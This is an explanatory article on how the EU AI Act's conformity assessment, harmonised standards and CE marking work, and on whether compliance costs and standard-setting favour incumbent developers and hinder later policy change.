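# How AI compliance regimes can entrench incumbent developers and make later policy change harder

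## What is an AI compliance regime, and what is the entrenchment argument?

An AI compliance regime is a set of rules that lets an AI product on the market if its maker can show that it meets certain requirements. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last of the main ones in August 2028. The Act applies the method of European product law to software that sorts job applicants or marks exams. Under that method, in use since 1985, EU legislators write general safety requirements for goods such as toys and machinery, leave the technical detail to standards bodies, and let many manufacturers check their own compliance.

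The entrenchment argument is critics' claim that such regimes favour large, established developers and are hard to change once running. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm trying to get in. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that burdens entrants more than incumbents. Course correction means a later change of policy, which may tighten, loosen or replace the rules. The critics worry that a government will adopt a compliance regime while it still knows little about AI, learn more, and then find that too many people have a stake in keeping the rules as they are.

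### From the text of the law to the CE mark

In a hypothetical example, a firm of thirty people in Ghent builds Shortlist, a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for each vacancy. The firm plans to start selling it to employers in January 2028.

The firm first has to find out which of the Act's four risk levels applies. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. The next level, high-risk AI systems, covers systems in one of the Act's listed sensitive uses and safety parts of regulated products. These must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the requirements. Everything else carries light duties or none. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high risk. *Employment*, the Commission's page of examples for companies, places job matching and ranking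 tools under point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the firm probably could not qualify by arguing that a recruiter always makes the final choice. In a similar case, where an employment agency's software ranks candidates for its caseworkers, the European Commission ruled out the exemption because the ranking directly affects which candidates employers see. The law firm McCann FitzGerald warns employers in *Employment Spotlight*, its commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, that human involvement alone does not change the classification.

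Shortlist therefore has to meet the high-risk requirements. Its maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, train and test on data that meets quality criteria, write technical documentation, build in logs, give employers proper instructions, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm must also run a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The Act states these requirements in general terms. It sets no maximum error rate for a CV ranker and no test for whether training data is too biased against older applicants.

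Harmonised standards fill that gap. These are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to give detail to an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write standards in ten areas, from data quality and logging to human oversight. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards and includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

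Once a standard is cited, a product that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement. Suppose a Belgian inspector doubts that a recruiter can really overrule Shortlist's rankings. If the firm has followed a cited standard on human oversight, the inspector has to prove that the product falls short. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", in the Act's wording as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, so following a standard on logging does not help a firm accused of using biased data. A firm may meet the requirements without following a standard, but then it has to argue from the Act's general wording that it complies. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission may write common specifications with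 the same legal effect, under *Article 41* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

For Shortlist, the firm carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to look at the product before it goes on sale. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the procedure, which has three checks. The firm verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, enters Shortlist in an EU database, and adds the CE mark, which is used on many kinds of goods to declare that a product meets EU law.

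Other products need a notified body, an organisation, often private, that an EU state has approved to carry out conformity assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which products need one. The maker of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must examine its quality management and documentation, or a public supervisory authority must do so if the system is for police or immigration use. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the procedure in that product's own law, which often involves a notified body. For the remaining sensitive uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, the maker assesses its own system whether or not it has followed a standard.

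The duties continue after the sale. The firm has to follow a plan for monitoring Shortlist's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within fifteen days. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the product. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that its maker planned and documented at the outset do not require a new assessment. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product law, can demand documents, order fixes and take a product off the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the maximum for a small firm is the lower of the two.

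The authority that inspects a CV ranker depends on who sells it. Shortlist runs on another company's language model, so its maker answers to the Belgian authorities. A large developer that sold a CV ranker built on its own general-purpose model would answer to the European Commission's AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced this division when it amended the AI Act in July 2026.

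### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Shortlist's maker cannot yet follow most of this path, because most of the standards are still drafts. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. They missed both. EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first to appear, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it at the end of July. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, and it has carried a presumption of conformity since then. It covers how a firm organises its work, but no standard has yet been cited for Shortlist's training data, logs or accuracy. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists all the other standards as still under development.

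The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. They were due to take effect for uses such as hiring on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them a few weeks beforehand, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late. The rules for the listed sensitive uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the starting date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. This kind of exemption for existing products is called grandfathering. It depends on when the maker sold the first unit. A rival that sells one copy of its CV ranker in November 2027 may keep selling identical copies without a conformity assessment, but Shortlist, arriving in January 2028, needs one from its first day. The exemption has a fixed end date only for systems meant for public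 authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Certificates, codes and disclosure rules

The AI Act's system is easy to confuse with schemes that have a different legal effect, such as certification, in which an outside body states in writing that a product or organisation meets a standard. In AI the usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation manages its AI work. Shortlist's maker could earn this certificate and show it to customers, but it would bring no presumption of conformity. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management that the Act requires, so it requested the standard that became EN 18286.

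The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Their developers go through no conformity assessment. Harmonised standards could in principle cover these models too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice. Its Commitment 8 has each developer decide who within the company owns the large-scale risks from its models, who oversees them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment line by line. A developer may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, but the code gives no presumption of conformity, as the European Union's legislators spelled out in July 2026. A signatory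 therefore still lacks the protection that a cited standard would bring.

American rules lean more on audits and disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law sets no minimum score, so it lets an employer publish poor results and keep using the tool. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law makes a developer show that its product meets set requirements before sale, so neither is a compliance regime in the strict sense. Parts of the entrenchment argument could still apply to them, since audits cost money and published frameworks can reassure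 people.

### The four links of the entrenchment argument

Some people who make the entrenchment argument think AI rules are too heavy, and others think the rules are far too weak and will stay that way. Both groups reason in four steps: compliance costs keep entrants out, incumbents shape the rules, visible compliance calms the public, and those who gain from the regime resist change.

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms because much of the expense is fixed and does not grow with sales. A quality management system and a technical file cost roughly the same whether a firm has thirty customers or three thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that getting Shortlist ready for the market costs €300,000. With thirty customers, the firm must recover €10,000 from each. A rival with three thousand customers needs only €100 from each, and it may already have lawyers and auditors on staff.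 If the gap is wide enough, some entrants sell themselves to an incumbent or never launch, leaving incumbents with less competition than they would have had without the rules.

Incumbents also help to write the requirements. Drafting a technical standard takes expertise and years of meetings, and a large company can spare engineers for this where a firm of thirty people cannot. The result can favour incumbents even if nobody acts in bad faith, because engineers tend to regard what their own company does as good practice. If the standard describes that practice, the company complies at little cost while an entrant has to rebuild. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. Outsiders can object only to the parts of the process they can see. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards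 for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, pressed the Commission for more openness about how the AI standards are developed.

The next step in the argument concerns public trust in marks and certificates. EU officials count trust among the benefits of the system, and the European Commission writes that harmonised standards "foster trust and market acceptance". Critics see a danger in that trust. A job applicant who hears that Shortlist carries a CE mark may suppose that some authority tested it, when the firm did the check itself. If a notified body has taken part, the mark differs only by a four-digit number after the letters. Critics argue that people who believe someone is dealing with the problem stop pressing for anything stronger, whether or not the product is safe, and that politicians then lose a reason to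 act.

Some groups also stand to lose if a compliance regime changes. An incumbent that has spent heavily on compliance has an asset that keeps its value only while the rules stand. Auditors, consultants and notified bodies earn their living from the rules, and officials build careers on them. Each of these groups gains enough to make lobbying worthwhile, while the cost of a bad regime is spread thinly across customers and firms that were never founded. The result may be lock-in, in which an arrangement persists because leaving it costs more than choosing another at the start would have.

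One step of the entrenchment argument can be true when others are false. Compliance costs could drive out entrants even if parliament rewrote the regime every two years. A regime could also be hard to change without giving incumbents any advantage, because thousands of small firms had adapted to it. The full argument requires that fewer competitors and friendlier rules give incumbents something worth defending, and that a calm public leaves them with few opponents.

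### Tightening, loosening and replacing

How hard it is to change policy later also depends on the change. A government may want to tighten the rules because AI has turned out more dangerous than legislators assumed, loosen them because they cost more than they are worth, or replace them with another kind of policy, such as licences for training large models or liability for the harm that AI causes. Different people gain and lose from each change, so a regime may block one but not another.

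If the Commission decided that notified bodies should check CV-screening systems after all, it would not need a new Act. Article 43, in the European Commission's online text, lets it extend outside assessment to the other sensitive uses by delegated act, a secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can veto. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Tightening the rules is therefore easy on paper, but under the entrenchment argument, firms that have just paid to comply with the present rules would resist, and a public that sees no need for more would be indifferent. The exceptions would be large incumbents, which may welcome stricter rules that burden their rivals more, and notified bodies, which would gain customers.

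If legislators instead wanted to take recruitment off the list of sensitive uses, every firm in the market would save money. Incumbents would have mixed feelings, since they would also lose a barrier that protected them, and consultants would lose business. People who assume the rules are in good order don't ask for stricter ones, but they may also not notice when a government weakens them, so public calm obstructs tightening but could make loosening easier.

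Lock-in is strongest against replacing a compliance regime, because replacement most threatens the groups that depend on it. If the EU dropped conformity assessment and made developers pay for the harm their systems do, then standards, technical files and the business of assessing products would lose most of their value at once. Incumbents, auditors and standards bodies might disagree about making the present rules stricter or looser, but they would have a common reason to oppose replacing them.

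For the same reason, a successful change in one direction is weak evidence about changes in other directions. The law of July 2026 loosened the regime for a time by postponing the high-risk rules. It also tightened the regime by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both changes left the method of requirements, standards and conformity assessment in place.

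## Do compliance costs keep new developers out?

Compliance costs are largely fixed, meaning they barely change with sales, so they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. An entrant also has to pay them before its first sale, with its founders' or investors' money, while an incumbent can use income from products it already sells. Under the AI Act, grandfathering will also spare some incumbents these costs at first. Whether this deters new firms depends on how large compliance costs are compared with a new developer's other costs.

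### The AI Act bill for a small firm and a large one

The most detailed public estimate of compliance costs comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), a project led by the Brussels think tank CEPS for the European Commission. It dates from April 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The estimate starts from an expert's figures for a firm of 100 people with no quality management system. Such a firm would spend €193,000 to €330,050 on building the system, paying for audits and getting one product through an outside review. It would then spend €71,400 a year, mostly on the salary of one person who keeps the system up to date.

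Take one firm with €1 million in revenue and ten staff, and another with €1 billion and 5,000 staff. The study's figures then give these shares of revenue:

| Cost as a share of revenue | €1 million firm | €1 billion firm |
|---|---|---|
| First year, same bill for both | 26–40% | 0.03–0.04% |
| First year, part of the bill growing with staff | 18–25% | 0.5–0.9% |
| Each later year | 7% | 0.007% |

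The top row exaggerates the gap, because a firm of 5,000 people has more to document than a firm of ten. The study therefore treats about half of the set-up cost as fixed and lets the rest grow with the number of employees. The middle row uses that formula, though far beyond the 100 employees for which the study designed it. The large firm's cost rises to between €5 million and €8.5 million, but the small firm still spends about thirty times as large a share of its revenue. The bottom row assumes one compliance officer per firm, which is optimistic for the large one.

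Measuring compliance costs as a share of revenue also understates the strain, because the money comes out of profit. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, gives an example from US food safety rules. Farms with sales between $25,000 and $250,000 spend about 6% of their sales on compliance. Farms keep about 10% of sales as income on average, so the rules take more than half of what a small farm would otherwise earn.

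The maker of Shortlist, the hypothetical CV ranker from Ghent, would pay less than the study's headline figures because the final Act lets it assess its own product. Without the outside audits and reviews, the study's formula puts the cost for a firm of thirty people at about €143,000 to €208,000 in the first year and about €62,000 a year afterwards. For a firm with annual revenue of €3 million, that is 5–7% of revenue in the first year and 2% in later years. A firm can survive that, but the cost would still be a good reason to sell a product that doesn't fall under the high-risk rules. Some of the companies that Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI for this reason.

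These estimates leave out outside legal advice, for which firms reported fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the income a firm loses while it waits to launch. They also exclude substantive work, such as improving training data and testing for robustness, which the study estimated separately at 17% of what a company invests in an AI system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) later explained that the full 17% applies only to a company that did none of this work as normal practice.

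CEPS wrote that clarification because the cost figures were being used in political arguments over the Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, had warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS objected that the Center had probably just added the set-up cost to a year's maintenance, and that only a firm without a quality management system would pay the full amount. But CEPS's own study gives €401,450 as the upper end of the first-year cost for a firm of 100 people, which weakens the objection. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving the cost of the system out of the official impact assessment, saying that most AI companies already had one and that counting it would be "misleading". That may be right for the average cost across the economy, but not for barriers to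 entry, because new firms are the most likely to lack a quality management system. Renda and colleagues wrote that the set-up cost might deter new entrants while having less effect on firms that had already paid it, though they also warned against overstating the harm.

Newer evidence suggests the old figures were roughly right, at least for outside assessors. The study assumed an auditor would charge €300 an hour, or €2,250 for a seven-and-a-half-hour day. BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, lists a price of €2,390 a day for examining a quality management system under the Act.

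### What European developers expect

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports interviews with 23 organisations that build AI products in Europe, including the language-model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They had between five and about 4,000 staff. Firms expected to spend around €100,000 a year on compliance staff, though some legal technology companies expected €200,000 to €300,000. One medical technology company put the cost of certification alone above €200,000. Founders and managers also expected to give 10–20% of their own time to standards, which cost estimates don't capture and which a start-up of fewer than twenty people can hardly spare.

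Most of the companies expected to need about twelve months to implement a single technical standard, even with outside help. They based this on experience with earlier standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the same study on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a range of six to twelve months. JTC 21 was planning about 35 standards and related documents. A firm can work on several at once, and some only give overviews or guidance, but the interviewers expected the whole set to take small firms years.

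When the interviews took place, the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, which would have left six to eight months between the final standards and the deadline. The postponement to 2 December 2027 has only partly solved that problem. For firms to have a full year before the new deadline, a standard would have had to be cited in the Official Journal by the beginning of December 2026. In late October, every standard except EN 18286, on quality management, was still under development.

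The firms also differed by stage and industry. Growth-stage start-ups had been preparing since mid-2023, while early-stage ones struggled to plan without clear timelines and detailed guidance. Healthcare companies already subject to medical device law were calmer than education companies, which had no experience with product regulation. A company new to AI can therefore still have an incumbent's advantage if it comes from an industry where someone on staff already knows how to write a technical file.

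Few of the companies interviewed took an active part in drafting the standards. Most small and medium-sized ones took part "rarely" or irregularly because they lacked money and knowledge, and several thought the process favoured large corporations. On top of the cost of compliance, a small firm must either pay to send someone to committee meetings or accept requirements that other companies wrote with their own products in mind.

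All of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the matter. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, a trade body that has lobbied for relief. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. The cost figures were forecasts, since no AI Act standard was yet in force, and 23 interviews cannot show how many firms will give up. The figures are consistent with the 2021 cost estimate, which is some reassurance because the two studies used different methods.

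In the same interviews, established healthcare and legal technology companies thought regulation might help the market by building trust, and some legal technology firms hoped compliance would win them clients. A recognised standard could also help entrants. Employers already know the big software companies, but an unknown firm like Shortlist needs a way to show that its product is sound. A standard can also be cheaper to follow than the Act's general wording, which a firm would otherwise need lawyers to interpret. That benefit depends on the standard being available and affordable, and so far neither is certain.

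### Training a frontier model costs far more than complying

The same compliance costs are very small relative to training costs for companies that train the most capable models. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites a cost of roughly $100 million for a training run of 10^26 computing operations in 2023. The highest first-year compliance cost in the 2021 study is less than half a percent of that.

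The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) directly compared the cost of compliance with the capital cost of building a model. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated the cost of the duties that the European Parliament then wanted to impose on general-purpose models, including risk evaluations, documentation and quality management. Its assumptions were likely to overstate that cost. They included San Francisco salaries, five people working full time for three months on each model, and a second outside evaluation after the model failed its first. Compliance still came to between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital cost of building the model. The final Act words these duties differently, and the largest companies now do much more safety work than the analysis covered, but the estimate would have to be many times too low for compliance to deter new developers as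 much as the cost of computing power does.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several. Foundation models, large models that other products can build on, are expensive to train and cheap to run, so the firm with the most users can charge the least for each use. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff also favour concentration. Leading developers could therefore become entrenched even without regulation. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to treat these developers somewhat like utilities, with rules on quality and access, because competition might be too weak to discipline them.

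Data is the more disputed of these barriers. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), the competition lawyer Alden Abbott argues that a large store of user data gives no lasting protection, because rivals can license data, generate it artificially, learn from a larger model's outputs or start from an open model. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and October 2024. The gap between the best closed and open models on one set of tests narrowed from about 8% to under 2% in a little over a year. These figures concern catching up with earlier leading models rather than training new ones, and Abbott accepts that a leading model still takes a great deal of computing power, talent and money.

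For products built on top of existing models, though, his evidence is strong. A few engineers can now start a CV-screening company without training a large model or owning a large data set. Vipra and Korinek also expected intense competition behind the frontier. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to products like these. They add a fixed cost in the part of the AI industry that is otherwise easiest to enter, where compliance can be one of a new firm's largest expenses. The Act adds very little cost in frontier training, where the market is already concentrated.

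Shortlist is built on another company's language model, so its maker also needs information about that model that only the model's developer can provide. Renda and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2021. They noted that if one company buys an AI system and retrains it on its own data, an assessor would probably want to examine both companies' data, and that a firm using open-source components may not be able to say how their makers trained them. A large developer that sells a CV ranker based on its own model already has these records, and would keep that advantage even if it and Shortlist's maker paid the same for compliance.

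### What the GDPR did to small firms

The best evidence on how European digital rules affect market entry comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It imposes large fixed costs on firms of every size, and economists have had years to measure its effects. It is not a compliance regime in the strict sense, because a firm needs no assessment before it starts selling.

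In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors' technology more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They dropped small vendors more often than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

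The R Street Institute cites the 17% increase as proof that the law triggered immediate consolidation, but leaves out the recovery. It also suggests that large platforms gained because users consent more readily to a company they know. Johnson and his co-authors tested whether consent requests drove the increase and found that they did not. More plausibly, website owners worried about liability cut the suppliers they trusted least, then became less cautious when few penalties followed. Shortlist could lose business in a similar way if nervous employers choose a well-known supplier, however much Shortlist has spent on compliance.

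The effect on mobile apps was larger and perhaps longer-lasting. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The fall in launches matters more than the loss of abandoned apps that nobody used, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, and some of those they never launched would have. The paper also models how developers decide to launch apps and how people choose among them, and predicts that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. This prediction depends on the model because the data end about a year and a half after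 the law began.

Investors also pulled back, at least at first. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU and American technology firms before and after the law took effect in May 2018. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that EU firms made 17.6% fewer deals a week than they would have without the law, and raised 39.6% less in an average deal. The method assumes that investment in the two regions would otherwise have moved together, so an unrelated boom in American deals would make the law look more harmful than it was. The estimates cover only the short run, so they cannot distinguish lost investment from investment that was postponed until investors understood the rules.

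Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed the evidence and found it mixed on regulation but fairly consistent on uncertainty. They report that firms delay investment when they cannot tell what the rules are or how regulators will enforce them, and that small firms do so most. They cite research on firms in 61 countries in which profits fell by an average of 8% at companies heavily exposed to EU markets. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT providers showed no significant fall. They also note that most start-ups fail for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as weak demand or lack of money.

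R Street uses banking as an example, reporting that the number of American community banks fell by 30% between 2012 and 2019, after the Dodd-Frank Act tightened financial rules. But the number had been falling since the 1980s, so this figure alone cannot show how much the Act contributed.

Three differences limit how far evidence from the GDPR applies to the AI Act. The GDPR covers almost any company that holds personal data, whereas the Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, though 33% of 113 AI companies in a survey cited by Kilian and colleagues thought theirs would. The GDPR also restricts the use of data, which many apps and advertisers depended on for income, while most of the AI Act's high-risk duties concern testing, records and procedures. The last difference matters most for entry. The GDPR applied to existing products from its first day, so old apps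 disappeared along with new ones. The AI Act exempts high-risk products already on the market, so a sudden wave of closures is unlikely. If the fixed cost deters anyone, it will mostly be firms that have not launched yet, which are harder to count.

### Relief for small firms

European legislators knew about the fixed-cost problem and wrote some relief into the Act. Small and medium-sized companies can submit simpler technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, can meet the quality management duty in a simplified way.

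The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that became law in July 2026, offered simplified quality management to every small and medium-sized company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also extended several privileges to a new group of "small mid-caps". Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* describes these as companies with up to 750 people and €150 million in turnover, and CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* lists lighter documentation and lower fines among the benefits they would receive.

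Simplified quality management targets the largest initial compliance cost for a firm that assesses its own product. In the 2021 estimate, setting up the quality management system accounts for about two-thirds of that firm's initial compliance spending, so halving the cost of the system would cut the total by about a third. The firm would still have to manage risks, test its data and keep records, because the simpler procedure does not lower the level of safety that the Act requires. Relief for small mid-caps has a mixed effect on competition, because the proposal would lower costs both for a firm of thirty and for an established software company with 700 employees and a thousand customers.

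The German AI Association, which represents many of these firms, welcomed the changes. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called the package a necessary correction to an approach that had put disproportionate burdens on European start-ups and smaller companies, and pointed to savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives that figure as the expected saving in administrative costs from a set of changes to digital laws that goes beyond the AI Act.

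Governments can also share some of the fixed costs by providing services that small firms would otherwise buy one by one. The consultancy Intellera modelled this in *The AI Act* (2022) for a company with 150 staff and €23.2 million in revenue. With help from EU-funded innovation hubs and testing facilities, the company's bill came to €229,444, according to a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. That is about 1% of its revenue. The result assumes that the hubs have the capacity and expertise to help everyone who asks. The smallest firms, which need the hubs most, would still pay a much higher share of their revenue.

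### Size thresholds in American frontier laws

Some American states exempt small developers from most frontier rules. California's SB 53 covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act was amended to be closer to California's law and uses the same revenue threshold. Illinois also limits its frontier law by developer size.

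A threshold of this kind reverses the usual effect of a fixed cost, because a new developer pays little or nothing until it has become large. But training costs fall every year, so a limit that counts only computing operations gradually catches smaller firms. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and a revenue test like the one in SB 53 has a similar effect. The size of a training run has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do, since newer models gain much of their ability from the computing power they use when answering. Some proposals would therefore base the threshold on a company's total AI spending instead of on any single model.

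Exempting small developers reduces safety if a small model can do serious harm. In frontier AI, protecting the public is mostly compatible with keeping the market open to new developers, because the most capable models have come from companies with very large budgets. The two goals conflict more in the AI Act's sensitive uses. An unfair CV ranker harms the applicants it rejects whatever the size of the company that made it, and those applicants would lose protection if small makers were exempt. Given that concern, the EU's choice to reduce paperwork for small firms but hold everyone to the same requirements makes more sense, though it leaves part of the barrier to entry in place.

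### Using AI to cut the bill

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they lean in opposite directions on AI regulation, argue that AI will shrink compliance costs. AI systems can already help track legal changes, draft documentation and reports, test other AI systems and train staff. Much of the 2021 estimate covers office work of this kind, including the €62,400 salary of the person who maintains the quality management system. If software did half of that job, Shortlist's maker would save about €31,000 a year. A company with a thousand times its revenue might save more in total, but the saving would matter far more to the smaller firm.

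Some costs would remain. O'Keefe and Frazier expect little saving on physical security, tests that need human participants or mandatory waiting periods. A firm also can't hand over its legal responsibility. Someone at Shortlist's maker still has to sign the declaration of conformity, and a careful person would want to understand the file first. Cheap compliance software could also make developers dependent on its vendors if only a few companies sell it, and O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments should approve such tools only when several vendors compete.

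One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. For example, a law against exporting certain dangerous models without permission would take effect only after the US commerce secretary had found an automated test that wrongly flags or wrongly clears no more than 1% of models, costs at most $10,000 per model and is available to every firm on fair terms. Large and small developers would then face a low, predictable cost. The clause's proponents admit that dangerous abilities might arrive before such a test does, making the law too late, and that officials would find it hard to measure how much a tool saves.

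The EU has considered something similar to an automatability trigger. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission first proposed to start the rules for high-risk AI only once standards or other support tools were available. The German AI Association, whose members stood to gain from the delay, complained that this created new uncertainty because companies could not plan around it. Legislators settled on fixed dates instead. A small firm deciding whether to hire a compliance officer needs to know when the rules begin, and under an automatability trigger it would have to guess the date from the progress of AI.

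## Who writes the standards, and who checks that they are met?

A small firm can plan around a fixed date, but what it must have ready by then depends mostly on the standards. A committee decides what the AI Act's general requirements mean for a product such as the hypothetical CV ranker Shortlist, and somebody else decides whether Shortlist meets the standards. Incumbents could have an advantage at both stages if they help write the standards and then choose and pay the people who check compliance.

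### How a draft becomes a standard

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. They set up their joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two years before they received the European Commission's request. The Commission replaced that request in 2025, after the Act's text was final.

A national standards body has to appoint each expert who joins JTC 21, and membership of that body costs money. Experts attend the committee's full meetings in national delegations, but they draft the standards in five working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standard-setting, including Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired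 JTC 21 at the time.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told the group that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Those who already have a written policy can then shape the draft. Staff numbers probably matter most at this stage. A large developer can offer its existing document on how it tests its models for bias as a first draft, while Shortlist's maker would have to take an engineer off the product to write one. Participants who join later mostly argue about text that someone else wrote.

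The working group settles the text by consensus, over months or years of meetings. Consensus is judged from the general view in the meeting, so a company gains by having several people there. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European Consumer Organisation, said that a company with branches in several EU countries can join the standards body in each one and seek a place in each delegation. She had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Another interviewee described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and all had the same line manager. Some sources suggested that large companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients publicly.

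A campaign group selected these accounts, some of them anonymous. They show that some companies have multiplied their voice, and how, but not how often this happens.

Once a draft is complete, the national bodies open it to public enquiry, and anyone can comment. For a firm of thirty people this is the most realistic way to take part, since reading one draft takes days rather than years. The firm still has to know that the enquiry is open and employ someone who can propose better wording, and the working group decides what to do with the comment. The national bodies then vote on the final text. Each forms its position in a domestic committee, so a multinational can argue its case in every national committee it belongs to.

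Money has the least influence at the final stage, when the European Commission reviews the finished standard. The Commission described this review in a reply to the European Ombudsman on 12 February 2026. For many product standards it relies on outside consultants, but for AI it uses staff from its own AI Office, with help from its science service, the Joint Research Centre. They work from a checklist of criteria, including that requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests are reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tested the checklist on every AI draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Even after the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

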